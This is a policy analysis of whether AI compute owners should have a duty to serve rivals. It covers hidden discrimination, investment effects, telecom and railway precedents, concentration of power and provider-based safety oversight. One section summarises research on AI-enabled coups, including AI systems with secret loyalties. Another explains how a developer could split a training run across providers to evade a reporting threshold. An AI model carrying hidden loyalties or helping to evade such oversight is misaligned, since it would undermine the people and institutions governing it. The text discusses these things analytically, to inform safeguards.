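A provider can charge its affiliate and its rivals the same price per hour, give them the same number of hours, and still favour the affiliate. The easiest way is to give the affiliate newer chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a developer that pays $3 an hour for one pays about $1.30 per H100-equivalent. A rival that pays $3 an hour for an H100 pays more than twice as much for the same computing power.

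Allocating compute in H100-equivalents instead of chips would help, but serving a model also depends heavily on memory. A provider could therefore give an outsider its full share of H100-equivalents in chips that are badly suited to serving models. Giving everyone the same mix of chips wouldn't solve this either, because a training run works best on identical machines.

Timing is harder to police. In 2025 CoreWeave cut the time between receiving hardware and renting it out from about three months to a few weeks. A provider that installed its own lab's machines in weeks and a rival's in three months could blame cabling or a late part. It could also delay a rival's repairs. Suppose a fault stops a large training run once a day. If engineers restart the provider's own lab's run after an hour, that lab loses about 4% of its time, but a rival that waits six hours loses 25%. The Interstate Commerce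 Commission likewise found that counting rail cars was not enough, because favoured mines also got more than their share of locomotives, track and terminals.

Contract terms can also exclude outsiders. A provider might offer everyone the same five-year contract, with a year's payment in advance and heavy penalties for unused hours. The provider's own lab could sign easily, since it would owe any penalties to its parent company, but a start-up might be unable to raise the money. In 2022, FERC proposed to examine the price and other terms whenever a pipeline's affiliate was the only customer to accept an offer. A compute regulator could use the same warning sign, but it would need a broad definition of an affiliate. FERC's standards for gas and electricity companies presume control at a 10% voting stake, which would miss an investor whose shares carry no votes.

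A regulator could avoid some of these measurements by letting outsiders choose first. In the example above, the owner would divide its 100,000 accelerators into five blocks of 20,000, each with its own network and delivery date. The outsiders would pick three, and the affiliate would get the other two. The owner would then have good reason to make the blocks equal, at least in ways outsiders could detect before choosing. It could still repair its affiliate's machines first, so the regulator would have to keep comparing repair times.

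## Effects on investment in new compute

Fair rules for dividing a cluster could still leave everyone with less compute if owners respond by building fewer clusters. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this risk as a reason for caution in *Trinko*, and owners would raise it against any access rule for compute.

### How an access rule could deter building

Companies build compute facilities partly for the profit they expect from keeping them to themselves. An access rule reduces that profit, mainly at successful facilities, because outsiders rarely seek access to the others. As a result, companies don't build some facilities that would otherwise have been only just worth building.

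Suppose a site costs $10 billion and is equally likely to return $16 billion or $6 billion in present value, which accounts for the delay before the money arrives. The average return is $11 billion, $1 billion more than the cost, so the company builds the site. An access rule then limits what the company can earn if the site succeeds.

| Limit on the owner's return | Return if the site succeeds | Return if it fails | Average return | Net value |
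|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| $14 billion | $14 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | –$1 billion |

A company that expected the $12 billion limit would not have built the site. The limit might still seem generous to a regulator who looked only at a successful site, because it is 20% more than the site cost.

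This argument is weaker for a public cloud, which already earns its money by renting to outsiders, than for a private cluster. If Google Cloud had to rent to one more developer at the market price, it would lose only what it could have gained by denying that developer compute.

The idea that outsiders seek access mainly to successful sites comes from research on telephone networks. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, explain that a right to lease lines at cost lets a newcomer wait until demand is clear, while the owner bears the loss if demand never comes. They also cite a theory in which newcomers lease when demand is weak and build their own networks when it is strong. With compute, newcomers seem more likely to wait and then lease, because a developer that needs accelerators during a boom cannot open its own site in time.

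Many projects would still be worth building under an access rule. If the $10 billion site were equally likely to return $24 billion or $6 billion, limiting returns to $20 billion would cut its expected net value from $5 billion to $3 billion, and the company would still build it. The rule would stop only projects that would otherwise have been barely profitable, and outsiders cannot tell how many there are.

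Even a cancelled project may not reduce the world's supply of compute straight away. As long as Nvidia can sell every accelerator TSMC makes for it, another buyer will take the chips Microsoft no longer wants. The effect would grow over several years, because chip and memory manufacturers plan new factories around the orders they expect.

### Paying for risk

A regulator can set the access price high enough to cover losses on failed sites. In the example, a successful site has to return 40% more than it cost, because a failed one loses 40%. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, calls this principle a "fair bet". When it required BT to open its new fibre network to competitors in 2010, it let BT choose the wholesale price, and it did not cap the price of a major service until 2018. Most of the chips in a data centre would not last eight years, so a similar delay for compute would leave the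 price of access to them uncapped for their whole life.

Owners may not trust such a promise. Once a company has spent the $10 billion, it will keep the site open at any price that covers the running costs, so a later regulator can cut the access price without losing existing compute. Grajek and Röller found signs of this in Europe, where regulators opened telephone networks further after the owners had invested more.

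Some governments temporarily exempt new facilities instead. European gas law allows a temporary exemption from third-party access for a major new pipeline or import terminal if the company would not otherwise take the risk of building it. In 2007 Germany tried to protect Deutsche Telekom's new broadband network in a similar way, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the German legislature had unlawfully restricted its regulator's discretion.

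Temporary exemptions from access rules suit pipelines better than chips. If an accelerator's rental price falls in line with a 30% yearly improvement in computing per dollar, a two-year exemption covers about 56% of what the chip earns over five years, and a three-year exemption covers about 75%. Either exemption would protect most of the investment, but rivals would get access only to hardware that frontier developers were already replacing.

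Companies that gain access may also invest more. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that oligopoly in AI can discourage investment and that regulation can encourage innovation by companies further down the supply chain. A start-up has good reason not to spend heavily on research if its only suitable supplier might cut it off. But most of the extra money would go to researchers, data and software. The investment would add compute only if the start-up became a large enough customer to justify a new site.

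Telecoms economists call a similar progression the "ladder of investment", in which newcomers lease at first, then build their own networks as they gain customers. Anthropic has climbed part of this ladder, moving from renting cloud capacity to negotiating a lease directly with a data centre developer. It did so without an access rule, so its example does not show that other developers need one.

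### Evidence from telephone networks

Grajek and Röller studied more than 70 fixed-line telephone operators in 20 EU countries over ten years. They scored each country by the number of legal measures that opened the main network to rivals. They then estimated how the value of operators' infrastructure responded to an increase in this score about as large as the average increase in the 15 older member states between 1997 and 2002.

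That increase cut the established companies' infrastructure by about 47% in the long run and raised the newcomers' by 96%. There were more newcomers, but each invested less. Because the newcomers were much smaller, the average country lost €1.1 billion of infrastructure from the established company and gained only €444 million from its rivals. Across the EU, the net loss was about €16.4 billion, or nearly 23% of the total.

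Grajek and Röller's result supports the argument that access rules deter investment, but they found no significant effect without a statistical correction. Regulators may open a network because its owner has invested heavily, which would hide any reduction in investment that the rules cause. To correct for this, Grajek and Röller used factors that influence a country's rules but should not directly affect its telephone companies, such as the rules in neighbouring countries.

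The correction is reasonable but imperfect, because newcomers such as Tele2 and Colt operated in several countries and a neighbour's rules could have changed their plans directly. Grajek and Röller disclosed at a 2011 seminar that Deutsche Telekom, which had an interest in the answer, initiated and supported the study. They also stress that they measured investment, not whether consumers were better off.

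*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) examined Britain in much finer detail, covering 4,265 local exchanges, the buildings where customers' lines meet, from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. BT had to let rivals install their own equipment in its exchanges and take control of individual lines. The study compared changes in broadband take-up at exchanges that rivals had entered with changes at those they had not.

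Rivals' entry into BT's exchanges raised broadband take-up by about 2.5 percentage points at first, but the effect faded and had turned negative by the end of 2009. Competition from cable, whose owner had no duty to admit rivals, raised take-up by about two percentage points, and that effect lasted. Nardotto and colleagues conclude that opening BT's exchanges mainly made people adopt broadband sooner.

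The lasting benefit was speed. In about a million tests from 2009, customers of rivals with their own equipment had connections 18.6% faster than BT's customers did, after adjusting for factors such as distance from the exchange and time of day. Analysys Mason's *Disentangling unbundling* notes that the fastest rivals were the last to install equipment, so theirs was newer. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to competition alone, although the rivals could install the newer equipment only because BT had to let them into its exchanges.

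BT's own customers had about the same speeds whether or not rivals had entered their exchange. This does not show whether the rules reduced BT's investment, because BT ran its service to national standards, and comparing exchanges would not reveal a nationwide cut in investment.

Studies of broadband take-up disagree with each other. Bouckaert, van Dijk and Verboven (2010) found that competition over leased lines held back take-up in a sample of OECD countries, while competition between separate networks increased it. Lee, Marcu and Lee (2011) found that access obligations sped up adoption. Neither result directly contradicts Grajek and Röller, since take-up can rise while investment falls.

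Cloud computing offers a small parallel to the British evidence on cable. Albrecht and Manne (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, cite research showing that Amazon's prices for rented computing fell by about 5% a year from 2009 to 2013, and by 10.5% a year from 2014 to 2016, after Microsoft had become a serious competitor. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that customers gain when another company builds its own cloud. An access rule that deterred other companies from building their own clouds would put that gain at risk.

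These studies of telephone networks are only a limited guide to compute. The most expensive part of BT's network was copper laid long before BT had to share it. Most AI compute is only a year or two old, so a rule that discouraged new purchases would reduce supply much sooner.

BT's rivals also brought their own equipment, whereas a developer that rents Google's TPUs does not. A closer equivalent to the BT case would be a right to install accelerators in another company's data centre, which could add to the supply of compute if the site had spare power.

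Suppose an access rule permanently cut new compute by 23%, the same proportion as Grajek and Röller's estimate for infrastructure. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, this would delay building by about three and a half months. If growth slowed to 30% a year, the delay would be a year.

### AT&T's patents

Compulsory sharing has a better record with inventions. The 1956 settlement that barred AT&T from data processing also made it license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on AT&T's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated the overall increase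 at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

AT&T still controlled most of the American telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so rival equipment makers had few potential customers even though they could use the patents for free. This probably explains the lack of progress in telecommunications, and it suggests that access to one input does little for companies that are still shut out in other ways.

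The study supports the idea that small companies would make good use of compute, but it is weak evidence that owners would keep building, because AT&T had already made the inventions and any number of companies could use a patent at once. A one-off order to share existing clusters would soon lose its value as the chips aged. A rule of lasting use would have to cover future clusters, and owners would take that into account before building them.

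### Spending in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so annual budgets are a better guide to what the companies will build soon.

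Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

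Budgets this large suggest that the companies expect high profits or are more afraid of falling behind than of earning a poor return. Either way, a modest access rule would probably not stop most construction. But the companies made these plans with no such rule in place, so their budgets are not evidence of how they would react to a strict one.

The Next Web also reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) warns that opaque debt is financing the build-out. Companies that rely on borrowing are more exposed to a rule that limits their returns, because they need the profits from good sites to cover the debts on bad ones. Neoclouds are the most exposed because they have no advertising or software business to fall back on.

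### If companies are building too much

Building fewer sites is a loss only if the unbuilt ones would have been worth their cost. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes companies as investing trillions of dollars based on tens of billions in revenue. That comparison is a little unfair, because the investment covers several years and revenue can grow. The shortage of compute in 2026 also suggests that companies had built too little. But sites that companies order during a shortage may not open until there is too much compute.

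Competition can cause overbuilding. Suppose two companies each build the $10 billion site from the earlier example, and the one that attracts more customers gets $16 billion while the other gets $6 billion. Together they receive $22 billion. If one site alone would have brought in $18 billion, the second adds only $4 billion of value for its $10 billion cost. Each company still builds because it expects an average profit of $1 billion.

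With a $12 billion limit, a single site would still earn its owner $2 billion, but a second company would expect to lose $1 billion and would not build. In this case, the access rule prevents a wasteful second site. A regulator could hardly rely on that result, though, because the same rule could also keep a company from building a site that customers badly needed.

Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the crash of 1873 bankrupted more than 100 American railways. After another wave of bankruptcies in the 1890s, financiers combined many of the survivors, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's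 track.

The hyperscalers could probably outlast smaller companies in the same way. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that their wealth lets them absorb short-term losses and gain in the long run. But market leaders can also fall in a crash. Barnett points out that Cisco was the world's most valuable company in March 2000, just before its shares collapsed.

Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom to the fibre bust that followed the late 1990s and expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy the failed companies' assets cheaply. These assets would be worth less than old fibre, which stayed useful for decades, because chips lose value quickly. Chips make up about 60% of a data centre's cost, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers.

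Buildings and power connections would hold their value better, so utilities and funds may well want them. A failed developer's researchers and customers would more likely go to a company that already runs an AI business, an outcome closer to the one Wheeler fears.

An access rule would do little to prevent those takeovers. Owners with idle accelerators look for customers even when no law requires it, so merger control would matter more than an access rule in a bust. An access rule could even cause more neoclouds to fail if it limited their profits in good years and left them with smaller reserves for bad ones. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by applying the rule only to the largest owners.

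## Effects on concentration of power

An access rule that left the world with somewhat less compute could still be worthwhile if it kept a few companies from becoming too powerful. But it would affect some kinds of power more than others.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or exclude competitors without losing much business. Political influence is the ability to shape what governments do and what voters hear. Very capable AI could also give its controller coercive power, the capacity to act against other people's will, for example by breaking into their computers or replacing soldiers who might refuse an order. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power more finely, separating economic power, influence over knowledge, influence over public narratives, formal authority and physical force.

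Narechania and Sitaraman argue that concentration in AI threatens equality and democracy. A few companies would take most of the profits, which would go mainly to executives, engineers and shareholders in a few rich countries. Wealthy companies lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on rules for their own industry. And if most people get their information through a handful of models, the companies that control them can influence which topics people discuss.

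Narechania and Sitaraman also cite research finding that wealthy Americans usually get their way when they disagree with the majority. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the policies in the best-known data set, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the disagreements. Even if wealth does bring that much influence, an access rule might not reduce the influence of compute owners, because an owner that had to rent compute to rivals at the market price would keep most of its income. The rule would do more to reduce the concentration of information, if new developers built models that people used.

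### Goodman's reply to Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto in 2026 that proposed distributing superintelligence widely and letting every person direct it. He acknowledged that compute would always be finite, so he said technology companies should build much more of it and commit "the significant majority" to people's individual goals.

In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) objects that the companies would still decide who got the compute, so everyone's personal AI would depend on a few owners. She thinks a democracy has to restrain private power as well as government, which Zuckerberg treats as the main threat to individual freedom. She draws on Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1980s book *Technologies of Freedom*. Pool wanted government to leave electronic publishing alone but recognised that publishers' freedom might require common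 carriage on the networks they used. Goodman would apply nondiscrimination, interconnection and common carrier duties to compute where necessary.

The comparison with publishing has a weakness, because accelerators are scarce and somebody has to decide who gets them. For an access rule to disperse power, four things therefore have to be true:

1. Control of compute gives its owner power over those who need it.
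2. A duty to serve takes away the owner's discretion.
3. The developers who gain access are numerous and independent.
4. The authority that allocates compute does not become a new centre of power.

### Owners and tenants

Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX show how much power a compute owner can have over even a very large tenant. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), in early 2026 Anthropic planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, and it had to limit its customers' usage. In May it leased all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models.

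Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then posted that the company could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. The condition was not in the press release, and Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the contract included it.

SpaceX may not need such a clause. Anthropic owes about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. A doubling would cost Anthropic another $37 billion a year. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk replied that SpaceX also bears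 a risk, because it would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap.

Anthropic and SpaceX can each hurt the other. Anthropic reportedly provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic also gets compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a shortage, though, SpaceX could replace Anthropic as a customer much more easily than Anthropic could find another 220,000 chips. A start-up renting 2,000 chips would never have as much leverage over SpaceX as Anthropic does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, likewise finds concentrated power most troubling when people cannot negotiate terms, change providers or obtain a review of decisions.

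A duty to serve would limit the owner's discretion. SpaceX would need a lawful reason to cut off Anthropic, and someone other than Musk would judge whether that reason was good enough. But the duty would not prevent Palihapitiya's price increase, because SpaceX could comply with a nondiscrimination rule by tripling every customer's price. Preventing that would require a price limit, which could discourage investment.

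The owner of a regulated compute facility would keep physical control of the machines. It could still see how many accelerators a rival was using, and perhaps guess when the rival was about to release a large model. It could also switch the machines off and dispute its legal duties afterwards. Tenants would have better legal protection than they do now, but would still depend on the owner.

### Two thought experiments

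If one developer supplied 80% of the AI models people use, it could raise its prices, influence what its users read and keep its best model for itself, even if it owned no accelerators and rented them from all five hyperscalers. A duty to serve would make this developer more secure, since the hyperscalers could no longer refuse to renew its contracts. The duty would reduce the developer's power only if smaller rivals used the same right of access to catch up.

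The real market somewhat resembles this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites 2025 figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute.

Fifty developers could each have 2% of the market and all rent their compute from one owner. A strict duty to serve and a regulated price would prevent the owner from favouring anyone or overcharging. This would remove most of its market power, but it would still collect rent from the entire industry and could spend the money on lobbying, including about its own regulation. A government could put pressure on all fifty developers by threatening only the owner. If the owner decided to break the law, it could cut off every developer at once and use all the machines for its own models.

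Fifty separate owners, each free to refuse customers, might treat start-ups less fairly than a single owner with a duty to serve. But nobody could take over the whole industry's compute by controlling one of the fifty. A duty to serve works only while the owner obeys the courts, so it protects better against exclusion than against coercion.

### Who would get the compute?

Large developers may take most of the capacity that a rule opens up. Suppose a country has a million accelerators. An owner's in-house lab uses 500,000, a second large developer uses 300,000, and twenty small developers use 10,000 each. A new rule requires the lab to give up 200,000 in an auction. The second developer wins 150,000 of them, and the small developers share the rest.

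| Accelerators used | Before the rule | After an auction | After a reserve for five small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's lab | 500,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Second large developer | 300,000 | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| Small developers | 10,000 each | 12,500 each | 50,000 each for five, 10,000 each for fifteen |
| Share of the two largest users | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Developers with at least 35,000 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

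The auction mostly replaces one leader with another. If the regulator instead reserves the 200,000 accelerators for five of the small developers, seven companies have enough accelerators for the frontier run in the earlier examples. But the regulator would have to choose the five, and more developers might race each other harder.

The number of independent developers needed to limit a leading developer's power depends on the kind of power. A single strong rival can limit the leader's prices, and might also stop the leader from using its AI to coerce others. The rival would do less to limit the leader's political influence, because two large AI companies often want the same things from a government.

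The newcomers may not be very independent either. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with compute, and a start-up might hesitate to compete with an investor that also supplies its compute. Access to compute also doesn't remove other barriers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the views of 272 experts, one anonymous participant warned that established companies can squeeze new labs through distribution, bundling and patent suits as well as compute.

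### The allocating authority

A government that could direct compute might favour its allies or punish its critics. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 supports this concern. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

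In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic were illegal. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling.

The US government used a different power in June, when it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to government access to future frontier models before their release.

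Neither action required control of compute, so the government already has a lot of power over AI companies. An allocation authority would give it a less visible way to use that power. The Pentagon had to publicly declare Anthropic a risk, but a compute regulator could move a critic down the queue and blame the shortage. Courts might also act too slowly. Anthropic won an injunction in March, but another court denied it similar relief in April, and Lin's ruling came six months after the original decision. A developer that lost its compute for that long would miss two three-month training runs.

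Leaving the decision to companies is not obviously more democratic. Fried explains the Pentagon's concern that a supplier able to suspend service in a crisis could veto elected leaders' decisions. Zuckerberg's fear of government power looks more reasonable after the events of 2026, but his proposal would leave allocation to Meta and its competitors, which voters cannot remove.

The danger depends largely on how much officials get to decide. An auction with published rules gives them fewer chances to reward friends than a competition judged on the merits of each project. An independent regulator, written reasons for decisions and appeals resolved within weeks would also help. But officials would still have some discretion, because someone has to define what counts as an affiliate, choose the size of the compute blocks and decide which customers are too dangerous to serve.

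### AI-enabled seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, and very capable AI could replace some of them. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to capabilities that would help a coup succeed.

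Among the ways AI could help a small group seize power, compute matters most for exclusive access to the most capable models. A developer with far more compute than anyone else could run many more copies of its best model and use them to improve the next one. If an access rule helped other developers build models of similar quality, a group inside one company would find it harder to act unopposed. The rule would do little to stop a president from ordering military AI systems to obey him personally, or an employee from hiding a secret loyalty in a widely used model. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats control of compute as something that could enable a coup, not as a coup in itself.

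Timing could matter as much as quantity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that when growth accelerates, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a developer's research output doubles in its first year, triples in its second and quadruples in its third, and a rival follows exactly one year behind. When the rival starts, the leader has twice its output. The leader has three times the rival's output a year later and four times the year after that.

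Giving both companies equal compute from then on would not close this gap if they followed the same growth path. The rival would have to get extra compute or copy some of the leader's methods. Growth may not accelerate this way, and followers often copy leaders. But if growth does accelerate this way, an access right that takes years of litigation to enforce would come too late.

### Access to models instead of compute

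Most people and companies will never train a frontier model, so a right to use one might help them more than a right to rent a cluster. Vipra and Korinek (2023) made an early case for this approach in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They thought the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to train but relatively little to provide to each additional customer. They suggested regulating developers somewhat like public utilities, with nondiscriminatory access similar to that for electricity, if frontier models became important enough to the economy.

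Vipra and Korinek gave the example of OpenAI granting Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which could have put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. They did not regard access to models as a substitute for competition between developers, so they also wanted regulators to keep the market open to newcomers, and mentioned barring cloud providers from investing in model developers. Their forecast of natural monopoly has been only partly right so far, since several companies still compete at the frontier.

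Access to models would reach many more people for the same amount of compute. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. The 10²⁶ operations of a large training run could instead generate about 500 trillion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, or 500,000 tokens for each of a billion people. Serving users is usually less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, each person would get 50,000 tokens.

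This kind of access could also help institutions that might resist a seizure of power. A court, a legislature or an opposition party could hardly train a frontier model, but could use one to find security flaws or analyse a suspicious order. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties for this reason.

A customer with access only to a finished model depends on its developer, which can change the model, limit what it will do, or keep a better one for itself. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected users because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic made it, not the companies that wanted the model. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June, every customer lost them at once. A company that had trained its own model on rented compute would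 still have had it.

Downloadable models avoid some of this dependence because the developer cannot easily take them back. Their users still need accelerators to run them, and Goodman cites research arguing that scarce compute undermines claims that open models democratise AI. A right to rent compute would help these users most if it covered small amounts for running models as well as large blocks for training them.

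## Effects on safety oversight

A right to rent compute would bring more developers into other companies' data centres, where the owners can partly observe what they do and can cut off their access. Some researchers want governments to enforce AI safety rules through these owners. But an owner with a duty to serve could no longer refuse a customer simply because it thought the customer was dangerous.

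### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers to airlines and banks, which already check identities and keep records for governments. It proposes four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

Providers already guard their buildings, update the software built into their hardware and keep customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues think these measures are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not experts with time and money. Customers remain responsible for their own staff and passwords, so a careless new developer could have its model stolen even from a well-guarded data centre.

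Record keeping is the easiest role because providers need most of the information for billing. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out who trained the model. Verification takes more work because the provider has to check customers' identities and whether they are doing what they reported. If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can close the customer's account. The provider cannot yet block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running unless it looks at the customer's code or data.

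A compute provider can probably tell what type of work a customer is doing, and how much compute it takes, without looking at the customer's code or data. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators run in sync for weeks, while the load from serving a model rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates many practice answers, which resembles serving users.

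To estimate how much computation a customer has used, the provider starts with chip-hours. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At their full rated 16-bit speed, the chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. If the customer used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the same 40% would give 1.2 × 10²⁶. To know whether the run had passed 10²⁶ operations, the provider would therefore need data on how the chips were working, as well as the chip-hours billed.

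The provider would still not know whether the training data included virus genomes, or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip processes it, will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing their secrets. That needs more research, so for now, enforcing a safety rule that depends on a model's contents requires an inspector with access to the developer's systems.

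### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to verify who their clients are, partly to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a similar duty for compute providers, in four steps:

1. The government sets a threshold, in total operations, that captures frontier training but few other customers. It revises the figure as training methods improve.
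2. Providers identify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matches a high-risk profile that the government has specified.
3. The Commerce Department builds the expertise to run the scheme and enforce it.
4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules, so that developers cannot avoid the checks by renting abroad.

A developer could evade the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting a training run between providers. If it performed 6 × 10²⁵ operations with one provider, then moved the half-trained model to another for 6 × 10²⁵ more, neither would see a run above the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work together, and ask the government to explain what information providers can share without breaking antitrust law. If providers reported to a regulator instead, the regulator could add up each developer's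 operations without giving competitors each other's customer lists.

The United States has begun developing such rules, mostly for foreign customers. A presidential order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, and an October 2023 order added a requirement to report those that train powerful models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* reports that it was still not final in May 2026. VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, expects the rule to survive, although President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

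The department did adopt a rule on remote access in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires overseas data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and to get a licence before supplying significant amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold in the rule's own unit of processing power, which converts to roughly 760 H100s. But neither the rule nor the 2024 proposal would make a data centre in Ohio check an American start-up that wanted 35,000 H100s.

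### The railways' duty to carry chlorine

Railways have already tested how far a duty to serve extends to dangerous cargo. Chlorine is useful for treating water, but it is a poisonous gas, and nine people died after a 2005 train derailment in South Carolina released some. A few years later US Magnesium, a producer in Utah, asked the Union Pacific railway to quote rates for carrying chlorine to four destinations in Texas and Louisiana. The journeys averaged 1,900 miles and passed through several large cities, including two areas the government considered likely terrorist targets.

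Union Pacific declined to quote rates and asked its federal regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, how far its duty went. According to the Board's notice in the Federal Register (2009), the railway argued that the risk was unnecessary because all four destinations had ample chlorine supplies within 300 miles. It also said that other government agencies had asked it to find ways to reduce such shipments.

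Those agencies did not support it. The Transportation Security Administration replied that it and the Department of Transportation had already studied the risks and written comprehensive rules to address them (Chemical Facility Security News, 2009). The department added that only Congress could change a common carrier's duty, according to Transport Topics' *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*.

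The Board ruled that Union Pacific had an "obligation to quote common carrier rates and provide service" (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, *USM v UP Oral Arguments*, 2009), and left safety to the two agencies. A chemical distributors' association said that an exception would have threatened the entire duty to carry hazardous materials (Bulk Transporter, *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation*, 2009). The distributors had an interest in the outcome, but their argument is sound. If a railway could refuse a shipment whenever the buyer had a closer source, it would be deciding who could sell chlorine to whom.

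A carrier that has to accept a customer can still try to drive that customer away with a high price. The ruling did not settle the price, and US Magnesium brought another case over two routes to Arizona. In January 2010, the Surface Transportation Board (2010) found Union Pacific's rates unreasonably high. US Magnesium could recover up to $1 million over five years.

Liability offers another way to do this. Union Pacific's terms made chlorine shippers cover its losses from accidents caused by third parties or acts of God, according to the Surface Transportation Board's announcement that it would review them. Such terms were still in dispute in 2023, when the American Chemistry Council (ACC 2023) complained that another railway, CPKC, was making shippers accept similar liabilities and buy at least $100 million of insurance.

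Cloud providers could copy these terms. OpenAI could probably afford $100 million of cover, but a start-up that had raised $200 million to train its first model probably could not. An access regulator would have to review insurance and liability clauses along with prices. It could not just ban them, because a provider forced to serve a risky customer and pay for any harm would have good reason to complain.

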